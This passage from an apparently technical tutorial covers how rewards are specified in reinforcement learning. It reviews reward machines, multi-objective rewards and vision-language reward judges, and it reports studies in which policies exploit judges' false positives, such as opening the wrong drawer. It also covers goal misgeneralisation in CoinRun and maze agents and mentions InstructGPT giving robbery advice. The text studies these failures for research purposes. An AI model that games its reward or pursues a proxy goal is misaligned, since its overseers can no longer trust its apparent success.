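A reward machine can also express the same-direction task without anyone choosing the direction in advance. It needs five states, one for "not moved yet" and one for each direction. The first move earns 1 and sets the direction, and each later move earns 1 if it matches. All four directions are then optimal, as the task requires. Similarly, two machine states would be enough to record whether the gripper had closed on the object, a piece of history that the first set of Meta-World rewards depended on.

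The extra memory makes the learning problem larger. A grid of 100 cells becomes 500 combinations of cell and machine state, and the policy has to observe both. Toro Icarte and colleagues partly offset this by having the agent work out what reward each step would have earned in the other machine states, much as hindsight relabelling works out rewards for other goals. A finite machine also cannot count without limit, so it cannot express a reward that depends on exactly how often the robot has visited a room over an unlimited period. The labelling function has to be right too, because if it labels tea as coffee, the machine will reward the wrong delivery.

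### More than one reward

Another approach is to give the agent several rewards at once and a minimum total for each. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the two-button example with two. Pressing button 1 earns 0 under both rewards, while pressing button 2 earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second. The minimum totals are 2 and −8. With γ = 0.9, the results are:

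| Policy | First total | Second total | Meets both minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 12 | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| 21 | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| 22 | 10 | −10 | No |

The first minimum excludes agents that press button 2 too rarely, and the second excludes those that press it too often. Miura proves that this approach can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from any unacceptable ones, provided that no policy in one group has the same discounted visit counts as a policy in the other. The approach may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, though one reward can often exclude several. Miura gives no algorithm for finding these rewards.

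The guarantee does not cover policies that act at random. An agent that chooses a button by coin toss at every step has expected totals of 5 and −5, so it meets both minimums even though it often presses the same button twice in a row. Adding more rewards cannot exclude this agent, because its expected visit counts are exactly halfway between those of 12 and 21, and it therefore meets any minimum that both of them meet.

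Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, instead rank rewards in strict order of priority. The agent compares policies on the first reward and uses the second only to break ties. This suits a designer who considers any increase in the risk of disaster worse than any delay, a preference that violates continuity. As with a single reward, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, whereas a problem that sets minimum totals for rewards may require random actions. But strict priority permits no trade-offs, so a robot that ranks safety first will take a route that is an hour longer to reduce the risk of an accident by one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore recommend it only for objectives that nobody would trade against each other.

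In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define a task with several objectives as a ranking of all policies. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. For example, suppose a robot serves two customers and should maximise the return of whichever is worse off. Serving only one customer gives returns of 10 and 0, while choosing between them at random gives 5 and 5. The random policy is best for this task, but its weighted sum is always the average of the sums for the other two policies, so it can't be higher than both.

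Their definition of a task is strict. If the designer only needs a given deterministic policy to be optimal, a Markov reward always exists, such as one that gives a reward of 1 whenever the action matches the policy. Skalse and Abate reply that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. This is a good reason to consider more than the optimal policy, but a designer can often tolerate some mistakes in the ranking. Skalse and Abate do not establish how much worse an agent would perform with the closest Markov reward.

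### Risk and possibility

A cautious agent may prefer a reliable result to a higher average. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first number, its total is always 1. If the designer scores each policy by its mean total minus three times the variance, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1. The best choice then depends on the first number, so the agent has to remember it.

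Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only in scale and by a constant. A designer therefore cannot make an agent cautious by finding a Markov reward whose return is, say, the logarithm of the original return. Some environments are exceptions, such as one where the agent can reach each state by only one route, so the state reveals the past. Using such an exception requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may fail in other environments.

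Skalse and Abate also identify *modal* tasks, such as "always be able to return to the start", which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. If a corridor has a one-way door from cell 3 to cell 4, the designer can express this task by penalising entry into cell 4. If the door is instead between cells 2 and 3, the same reward lets the agent go through it without penalty. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a suitable reward in each environment, but that no single ordinary reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't actually depend on what the agent could do.

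They suggest algorithms that account for the environment's possible transitions, and give the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues as an example. With that method, the designer doesn't have to list irreversible actions by hand, but computing exactly which states the agent can still reach takes too much memory in large environments.

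## Rewards learned from written instructions

Reward machines and extra rewards let designers express more, but someone still has to write them for each task. Meta-World's designers wrote rewards for 50 tasks and needed two attempts. A household robot would face far more tasks. With 14 objects and ten places, the instruction "move X to Y" alone covers 140, and a person can ask for any of them in one short sentence. If a model could learn a reward function r(s, a, g), where g is that sentence, nobody would have to write a separate reward for each task. Words also recur across tasks, so a model that has learned "cup" from one instruction and "bedroom" from another might correctly score "move the cup to the bedroom" without having seen that instruction before.

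The robot arm that learned from relabelled failures got its reward from a fixed test, so the reward was correct for the stated goal by construction. A learned reward function has no such guarantee, because it takes the goal as an input and its output can depend on that input in the wrong way or not at all, just as a policy's can.

### Working backwards from demonstrations

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, learned rewards by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. They assume that a demonstrator chooses each trajectory with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its return. Suppose an agent can go to the kitchen or the bedroom. If both trips have the same return, the model predicts each of them half the time. If the kitchen's return is higher by 2, that trip is e², or about 7.4, times as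 likely, and its probability is 88%. Training looks for the reward that makes the real demonstrations most probable:

maximise over θ: the average over tasks of E[ log p_θ(τ | instruction) ]

Here τ is a demonstrated trajectory and θ denotes the parameters of the neural network that computes the reward. The same network computes the reward for every task, and only the instruction specifies which task that is.

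The method updates the reward by comparing how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state with how often an agent following the current reward would. It raises the reward where the demonstrator's count is higher and lowers it where the count is lower. Suppose all the demonstrations of "go to the cup" end in the kitchen, but an agent following the current reward goes to the bedroom half the time. The update raises the reward for what the agent sees in the kitchen and lowers it for what it sees in the bedroom. In another house, the cup may be in the bedroom. The network is trained on demonstrations from both houses, and it fits them best by assigning high reward to views that contain a cup.

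Each update to the reward function requires finding the best policy under the current one, which would normally take a full run of reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues avoided this by training in simulated houses and giving the algorithm each house's layout and rules, so it could calculate the policy exactly. The learned reward function takes only the camera view, the action and the instruction as input, so it also works in a house without a map.

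### Old houses and new ones

The experiments used 76 house layouts, each divided into a grid. The agent could step forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down an object. It received four small images, one for each compass direction, with every pixel already labeled, for example as "cup" or "bed". A program wrote the instructions from two patterns, "go to X" and "move X to Y". Of the 1,413 tasks, 1,004 were for training, 236 were new tasks in the same houses, and 173 were in new houses.

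For comparison, Fu and colleagues trained a policy with nearly the same network to copy the best action for each instruction. They also fitted a network directly to the true rewards, which shows roughly how well a learned reward could do. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
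| Learned reward, exact planner | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Learned reward, ordinary Q-learning | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Network fitted to true rewards, exact planner | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

A reward might transfer where a policy does not because it has less to learn. The reward for "go to the fruit bowl" only has to recognise the bowl, which looks much the same in every house, while a copied policy has to turn the instruction into a route through unfamiliar rooms. In new houses, the copied policy never moved an object to its destination, while the learned reward led to success on 32% of those tasks.

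This comparison favours the reward, because the exact planner knew the layout of the new house and the copied policy did not. A deep Q-network that learned from the reward without that knowledge succeeded in 8.0% of cases in new houses, no better than the copied policy. Exploration was part of the difficulty, since even the network fitted to true rewards led to success in only 9.2% of cases. Adding a shaping term that guided the agent towards the goal raised this to 57.5%, but the inverse-learned reward reached only 14.9% with the same help. Fu and colleagues suspect that noise in the learned reward is responsible, because a planner that knows about the large reward at the goal can disregard small errors elsewhere, while an agent that has not yet found the goal follows them. The learned rewards therefore carried over to new houses, but an ordinary learner could make little use of them.

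Some of the rewards were also wrong. A common error was to reward the agent for carrying an object to its destination without putting it down, which is reward misspecification. Some houses contained two beds, so the goal "move the cup to the bed" was underspecified.

### One video, three instructions

Fu and colleagues trained their network from scratch on a small vocabulary. Newer systems start from a *vision-language model*, which has already been trained on large collections of images and text and can answer questions about a video. The model takes the instruction and a video of the robot's attempt, and returns a score that serves as the reward. Because the video covers the whole attempt, the score can depend on earlier events, unlike a Markov reward.

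Suppose a video shows a robot arm pushing a cup to the left and brushing against a plate on the way. Every row below uses the same video, so only the instruction can change the verdict.

| Instruction | Correct reward | Reward from a judge of plausible activity |
|---|---|---|
| Push the cup left | 1 | 0.9 |
| Lift the cup | 0 | 0.9 |
| Push the cup left without touching the plate | 0 | 0.9 |

The judge in the last column has learned to recognize competent robot videos, in which the arm reaches an object, the object moves smoothly and the arm withdraws. It is right about the first instruction and wrong about the other two. It would score very well on a test that contained only successful videos, each paired with its own instruction.

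A common test checks whether a judge's score rises steadily during a successful video, but *TOPReward* (2026) points out that a judge can pass without using the instruction at all. TOPReward is itself a judge, which asks a vision-language model whether the robot has completed the task and uses the probability of a positive answer as its score. In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that TOPReward's larger version produced scores that correlated at 0.94 with the order of events in successful videos. When they played each video forwards and then backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its work, the average correlation with real progress fell to 0.25.

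Policies can also ignore instructions undetected. *InstructMove* (2026) reports that the robot policy π0.5 lifted some object in about 65% of trials even when the instruction was empty or named something that was not there. In a scene with one obvious thing to do, success is weak evidence that the robot followed the instruction.

### Evidence for learned rewards

Most recordings of robots show successes, so a reward model trained on them sees few examples that deserve a low score. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created failures by keeping a successful video and changing its instruction. This reverses hindsight relabelling by turning a success at one task into a failure at another. For instance, the cup video would appear again with the instruction "lift the cup" and a low score. *RoboReward* also cut videos short, before the robot finished the task.

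They trained two judges, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on about 45,000 examples. The judges give a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). The test set had 2,831 human-checked examples from 14 kinds of robot, with task descriptions that did not occur in training. The larger judge was off by 0.67 points on average, the best result among 22 models. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics, by 0.91. Without the artificial failures, the smaller judge's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. Accuracy also varied between robots, and the larger judge was off by 1.39 on data from one two-armed robot.

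Lee and colleagues then used the larger judge to train a physical arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each. The arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. On the same two tasks, it reached 75% and 90% with rewards from a person, and 10% and 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The learned judge therefore provided much of the benefit of human scoring without anyone watching each training attempt.

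In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million recordings, including failed attempts. The model also learns from pairs of videos which one carries out the instruction better, so failed attempts don't need exact scores. Some pairs include a video of a different task, which the model learns to score at zero. In 45 minutes or less, training with this model raised a physical robot arm's success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward's model. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboReward's tendency to give top scores to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object.

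### Evidence against them

RoboValue applies something close to the cup test to 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world. Liu and colleagues paired each video of a successful attempt with its true instruction and four altered ones, which changed the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. A judge passes the test on a video if its score rises more under the true instruction than under any of the altered ones. A judge that guessed at random would pass about one time in five. The table shows how often, in per cent, judges favoured the true instruction over each kind of altered one. Flora is a judge trained to grade partial results and individual steps.

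| Judge | Object | Action | Placement | Constraint | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 81 | 95 | 88 | 99 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66 | 94 | 86 | 91 | 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 94 | 87 | 91 | 47 |
| Robometer, 4B | 54 | 85 | 71 | 72 | 29 |
| RoboReward, 8B | 36 | 42 | 47 | 63 | 13 |

All six judges did worst when the altered instruction named the wrong object. For a video of a cup being pushed left, most would detect that "lift the cup" is wrong but might well accept "push the bowl left". RoboReward often gave the same score under the original and altered instructions, partly because its scale has only five steps. Robo-Dopamine 2.0, which also receives a demonstration of the task, was the clearest case of a judge ignoring the instruction. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored successes above failures in 86% of comparisons but passed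 the altered-instruction test on only 1% of videos. It apparently compares each attempt with the demonstration and makes little use of the instruction.

How the methods rank also depends on the test. In a comparison with 20 candidate instructions per video, *TOPReward* reports that its own method put 42% of the score on the matching instruction, compared with 15% for Robometer and 5% expected by chance. Liu and colleagues found that Robometer was much better than TOPReward at telling different tasks apart, but slightly worse on altered instructions.

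A judge should also keep its verdict when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this with 2,390 robot videos and 21,673 paraphrases. When they replaced words with synonyms, GPT-5.1 gave both a failing and a passing score to the same attempt for 15% of videos. When they restated an action as the result it should produce, or the reverse, this rose to 30%. For RoboReward, a smaller judge, the rates were 3% and 9%. Some of this consistency may come from ignoring the instruction, since a judge that ignored it completely would never contradict itself. But RoboReward was also the most accurate judge in this test, which used videos from its own benchmark, so ignoring the instruction can't be the whole explanation.

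Training a judge on one type of robot may not help it with others. The judge in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) scored a success above a failure about 99% of the time on a familiar type of robot, but 89% of the time on robots and laboratories that were new to it. The same model without the extra training reached 90% on the new ones.

### How a policy exploits false positives

A *false positive* is a reward for an attempt that did not carry out the instruction. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that false positives do more damage than *false negatives*, which are successes that go unrewarded. An agent that misses a reward can still earn it on a later success, but a false positive reinforces the wrong behaviour. In the paper's simulated experiments, false positives lowered the agents' final scores more than false negatives did. The reward models studied measured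 the similarity between a trajectory and an instruction, and gave high scores even when the instruction prohibited what the agent had done.

In the worst case, a policy learns only how to get higher rewards from the model judging it, not how to do the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on Meta-World's nut-assembly task using rewards from an unmodified vision-language model. The rewards rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

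That failure is easy to detect by measuring real success, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, describe one that this check misses. They told a simulated robot to open the middle of three drawers and used Robometer's judge as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but attempts that opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training the same policy on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

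In the cup example, training can make both clean pushes and pushes that hit the plate more common. Suppose the instruction is "push the cup left without touching the plate". At first, 10% of attempts are clean pushes, 10% push the cup but hit the plate, and 80% fail to move the cup. The judge gives them rewards of 0.65, 0.6 and 0.25. Training often maximises the expected reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The best policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each attempt by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1/3, the multipliers are about 7.0, 6.0 and 2.1. Clean pushes rise to 23% of attempts and pushes that hit the plate rise to 20%.

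Attempts that hit the plate become more common even though the judge scores clean pushes higher, because they still score 0.6, far above the average of 0.325. If they scored 0.2, their share would fall to 7%. Luo and colleagues' drawer scores follow the same pattern, with 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 on average.

Before training, the judge, Robometer, was worse at telling the right drawer from the wrong one than its overall accuracy suggested. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only about one failure in six opened the wrong drawer, and most of the others made little progress and were easy to recognise. It scored successes above wrong-drawer attempts only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one.

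The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Over 120 trials for each kind of training, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24% of the time, compared with 10% for policies trained on task completion and 8% before training. The 14-point difference between the two kinds of training has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Liang and colleagues had found that their judge taught a robot to avoid moving the wrong object, so the problem doesn't arise in every task. Luo and colleagues recommend training judges on more videos in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

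### Checks and repairs

Luo and colleagues' explanation gives a test that a designer can run before training. The designer collects attempts from the initial policy, labels those that use the wrong object, and compares their average score with the average for the attempts they could replace. If the wrong-object attempts score higher, training should make them more common. The test took 120 to 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The prediction was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them they made it before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, they predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase in two other arrangements, and the wrong stacks disappeared in both.

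The simplest way to reduce false positives is to raise the threshold for counting an attempt as a success. *VLAW* (2026) requires the judge's probability for "yes" to exceed 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives in a sample of 40 attempts. A higher threshold will not help when the judge assigns a high probability to "yes" for the wrong object.

Gumbsch and colleagues instead rewrite the instruction given to the model that judges success. A second model proposes new wordings, and the method keeps those that work best on a few demonstrations, giving far more weight to avoiding false positives than to recognising successes. For moving a can, the judge rewarded 26.1% of unfinished clips with the original wording and none with the new one, but the share of finished clips it recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. These clips were also used to choose the wording, so the figures overstate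 how well it works. In a stronger test, a physical robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-defined success test. One rewritten instruction called a blue stick red because the judge identified it as red, so a wording that works for the judge may mislead a person.

Luo and colleagues' own repair works in simulation. After each attempt, they return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, render the images again and have the same judge rescore them. Opening the upper drawer then earns nothing, because the new images show it in its original position. On the drawer task, this raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.9. The simulator could also check directly whether the middle drawer is open, but that would require a separate success test for each task, whereas the repair needs only the names of the objects.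 The repair does not correct mistakes about the named object. If the instruction is "lift the cup" and the robot pushes it, the cup stays where the robot left it, so the new images show the same push as before.

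## Agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

The judges in the last section sometimes rewarded a robot for opening the wrong drawer. The video games in Langosco and colleagues' 2022 experiments don't have this problem, because each game detects when the agent touches a coin, reaches a piece of cheese or opens a chest, and rewards nothing else. The agents still learned to pursue other things. The agent sees the screen but gets no separate goal input, so the picture of the coin serves as g by showing where to go.

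### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always beside the wall at the right end. They then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent mostly ran past the coin, but still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level.

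An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the experiment also measured how often agents touched an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so the coin did influence them slightly.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure rate. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) is an earlier account of the same experiments, and one reader estimated from its graph that the rate fell to about a third. The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins grew.

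"Move right" and "go to the end wall" would both explain the original failure. Langosco and colleagues tested these explanations on the two parts of the trained network. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates the return the agent can expect from its current state. Training uses this estimate to decide which actions to reinforce. In 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall. This suggests that even a critic with correct values might not produce an actor with the right goal.

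Evidence from inside the network is less clear. Earlier research found that a CoinRun agent's value estimate responded to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco moved the coin, this response generally disappeared. Jacob Hilton, one of the earlier researchers, agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he pointed out that the network had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only thing that changed.

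### Cheese in a corner and too many keys

In another game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they tested it with the cheese in random places, it went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region of that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. Some of the agents that used location had therefore trained on many mazes in which going to the corner was not enough.

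The third game is a maze with keys and chests. Each key opens one chest and is then used up, and the agent receives a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent took detours to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen and never opened the remaining chests.

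In a training maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, every key is worth fetching because each one opens another chest. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, fetching seven of the keys only wastes time. Langosco and colleagues suggest that "collect keys" was easier to learn because the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, so this proxy gives more frequent feedback. But the same reader of the 2021 account asked whether "collect all the keys, then open all the chests" would describe the agent just as well. If so, the agent would eventually open every chest and lose only time, except when the inventory distracted it.

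### Two definitions

A trained agent can also fail in a new environment because its skills no longer work. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent that receives images with altered contrast. But the agent tested with a moved coin still got past enemies and obstacles. It kept these skills because its training levels varied in everything except the coin's position.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines goal misgeneralisation by two conditions. The agent receives low reward in the new environment, and its movements there are, on average, more probable if they came from an agent pursuing some reward than if they came from a "device", meaning a fixed rule for reacting to observations. The first probability is averaged over the rewards the agent might pursue, and the second over possible rules.

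Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a 99.99% probability that paths leading straight to the goal's old position came from an agent, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random unless they met a memorised route. However, simple programs produced these paths, not trained networks, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

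Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system. It requires the capability condition from the first section, and behaviour that fits some other goal and not the intended one. The two definitions can give different results for the same agent. Suppose a CoinRun agent had learned only to run right and jump. Its movements would still look goal-directed, so it could meet Langosco and colleagues' definition. But if it needed long retraining to go back for a coin, it would not meet Shah and colleagues' capability condition.

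One of Shah and colleagues' examples involves no reward. They prompted Gopher, a language model, with worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns in an arithmetic expression and then calculated the answer. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. The worked examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something", and only an expression without unknowns could distinguish between the two rules.

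The coin agent scores badly when it misses the coin, so its reward record, like the colour-following robot's, shows that the reward was not at fault.

This check is harder to apply to InstructGPT, another of Shah and colleagues' examples. OpenAI trained this language model with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it would give detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. That looks like goal misgeneralisation, but the raters had been told to put helpfulness first during training. When Shah and colleagues asked InstructGPT's developers about such answers, the developers guessed that some raters would have scored them high and others low. Whether the reward was at fault depends on whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, which the training record may not show.

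### Why the wrong goal costs so little in training

In the cheese maze, levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, like the red parcels for cell 5, and most of the others are distinguishing. Suppose the distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and the corner policy loses 1 on each of them. Its average loss is then

(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

A policy's *regret* on a level is the best return possible there minus the policy's own return. The corner policy's average regret is α, but its worst-case regret is 1, however small α is. The table compares three policies when α is 0.01. The clumsy policy heads for the cheese but fails by accident 2% of the time in every level.

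| Policy | Regret, cheese in corner | Regret, cheese elsewhere | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese, clumsily | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Standard training maximises average return, so it ranks the corner policy above the clumsy one. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of levels after training, the corner policy loses 0.9 on average, while the clumsy one still loses 0.02. Ranking by worst-case regret places the clumsy policy above the corner policy before either is deployed.

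This calculation is also the core of the proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, that standard training can accept a policy with the wrong goal. The corner policy is acceptable if α is no larger than ε, the shortfall in average return that training allows. Whether training produces the corner policy depends on which of the acceptable policies is easier for the network to learn.

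### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training a policy to make its worst-case regret as small as possible:

minimise over π: the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Here Λ is any mixture of levels and G is the policy's average regret on that mixture. An *adversary* chooses the mixture to make regret high, while the agent trains to make it low. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise the mouse's regret by choosing more levels with the cheese away from the corner. The mouse then trains more on levels where ignoring the cheese means missing the reward.

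They prove that any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on every mixture of levels, including those it meets after deployment. The smallest possible worst-case regret is 0, because a policy that observes the whole level can, in principle, play each one perfectly. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on the adversary's worst mixture, and therefore on any deployment mixture. If the adversary finds only a nearly worst mixture, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far it falls short. The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't observe everything relevant about the level, because some regret is then unavoidable, as it was for the delivery robot with the hidden goal.

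The adversary looks for high regret instead of low return because some levels are impossible. If walls surround the cheese, every policy earns 0, so an adversary looking for the lowest return could choose that maze even though it gives the agent nothing to learn. Regret in that maze is also 0, so an adversary looking for high regret will choose a different maze.

The experiments used three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, which this time was the top left. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to go to the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried none and all. They compared three methods:

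- *Domain randomisation*, the standard method, trains on levels drawn at random from the fixed mixture.
- *Robust prioritised level replay* (PLR⊥) draws levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret in a store for training.
- *ACCEL* does the same and also makes random edits to stored levels, producing new levels similar to the ones the agent finds hard.

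With domain randomisation, agents pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in the corner maze and in keys and chests, or about 1% in the dish maze. Both regret-based methods usually increased the share of distinguishing levels during training. In the corner maze, agents trained with every version of these methods generalised correctly when the original share was 1%, and some did at lower shares.

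These thresholds are higher than the CoinRun result might suggest, since 2% made a large difference there. A designer can't assume that a percentage that works in one game will work in another. Training for much longer helped domain randomisation slightly in the dish maze, which fits the theory, because longer training should reduce the shortfall ε.

### Where regret training fails

The adversary can only select distinguishing levels that it has found. PLR⊥ finds none if the original mixture contains none, and few if they are very rare. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could make more levels like those already stored but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original mixture had no distinguishing levels.

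Estimating regret is also difficult because it requires knowing the best possible return on each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated this return exactly, using an algorithm that solves the level. With these values, ACCEL generalised correctly in all three worlds at every share above zero that they tested, even one in 100,000. Most real tasks have no such algorithm. The researchers also tried using the highest return the agent had achieved on the level as an estimate, but ACCEL then did worse than domain randomisation on keys and chests.

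For example, suppose a level has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the agent spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one chest. If its current policy also opens one, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, but its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. The adversary therefore discards the level when the agent most needs to train on it. In the corner maze, by contrast, a mouse will occasionally find misplaced cheese by accident, which makes the estimate accurate.

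The method also assumes that the designer can train the agent in the unusual levels and that the reward is correct there. Both assumptions hold in a grid world. But designers usually test a reward on ordinary cases, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wrong in rare ones. An adversary searching for high regret could fill training with levels where the reward is misspecified, and the agent would learn whatever behavior the faulty reward reinforces.

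### Feedback from a language model

A different remedy leaves the training levels as they are and changes the reward. In their experiments on the cheese maze, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo to review the agent's behaviour partway through training. The method has these steps:

1. Train the agent with the ordinary reward for two-thirds of its 75 million steps, with the cheese in or near the upper right corner.
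2. Show GPT-4 records of the agent's paths and ask how its behaviour might fail to generalise.
3. Follow its suggestion to vary the cheese's position, and record the agent's paths in the new mazes.
4. Show GPT-4 pairs of these paths and ask which is better.
5. Train a reward model to predict its answers.
6. Finish training in the original mazes, using the reward model.

In step 2, GPT-4 identified the confusion between cheese and corner in 80% of queries. The prompt made this easier by telling it that the mouse might fail in other settings and asking for possible reasons. One of GPT-4's published answers listed eight reasons, including changes in maze size and moving walls. Nait El Barj and Sautory pursued only the one they already knew to be the problem.

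GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of paths. It slightly favored whichever path came second, so Nait El Barj and Sautory asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. In a separate test, it judged correctly whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It solved only 10% of mazes itself, and the ones it solved all needed three moves or fewer. A model can therefore give useful feedback on a task it usually fails at, though this feedback contained many errors.

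With the new reward, the agent still earned the maximum on its training levels. On mazes with the cheese in random places, it did better than the standard agent for seven of the ten sizes of training region tested, and about as well for the other three. The improvement was largest for a region of size 4, and there was none for size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. Even a perfect reward model could not have helped at size 1, because training continued in the original mazes, where going to the cheese and going to the corner were the same behaviour. For larger regions, the reward model could penalise the agent for going to the corner when the cheese was a few squares away.

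Regret training would handle the same problem by keeping the original reward and giving the agent more mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Nait El Barj and Sautory recognise that training on GPT-4's suggested mazes would be simpler, but they designed their method for cases in which the designer cannot change the training environment or has no reliable reward for the new one. Their method replaces a correct reward with one learned from a judge that makes mistakes, which could lead to the false positives described in the previous section. Nobody has shown which method works better, since the two studies used different mazes and did not compare the methods directly.

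### Does it make sense to talk about goals?

One objection is that these failures are ordinary *underspecification*, in which several rules fit the training data and the data do not determine which one a system learns. (This differs from an underspecified goal, where the goal signal itself fits several tasks.) An image classifier meant to recognise huskies may learn to recognise snow, and nobody needs to attribute a goal to it. Dorn's *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* also traces many cases to underspecification. Langosco and colleagues accept that it occurs in CoinRun and the cheese maze, and that the agent will then fail unless the learning algorithm happens to favour the intended behaviour.

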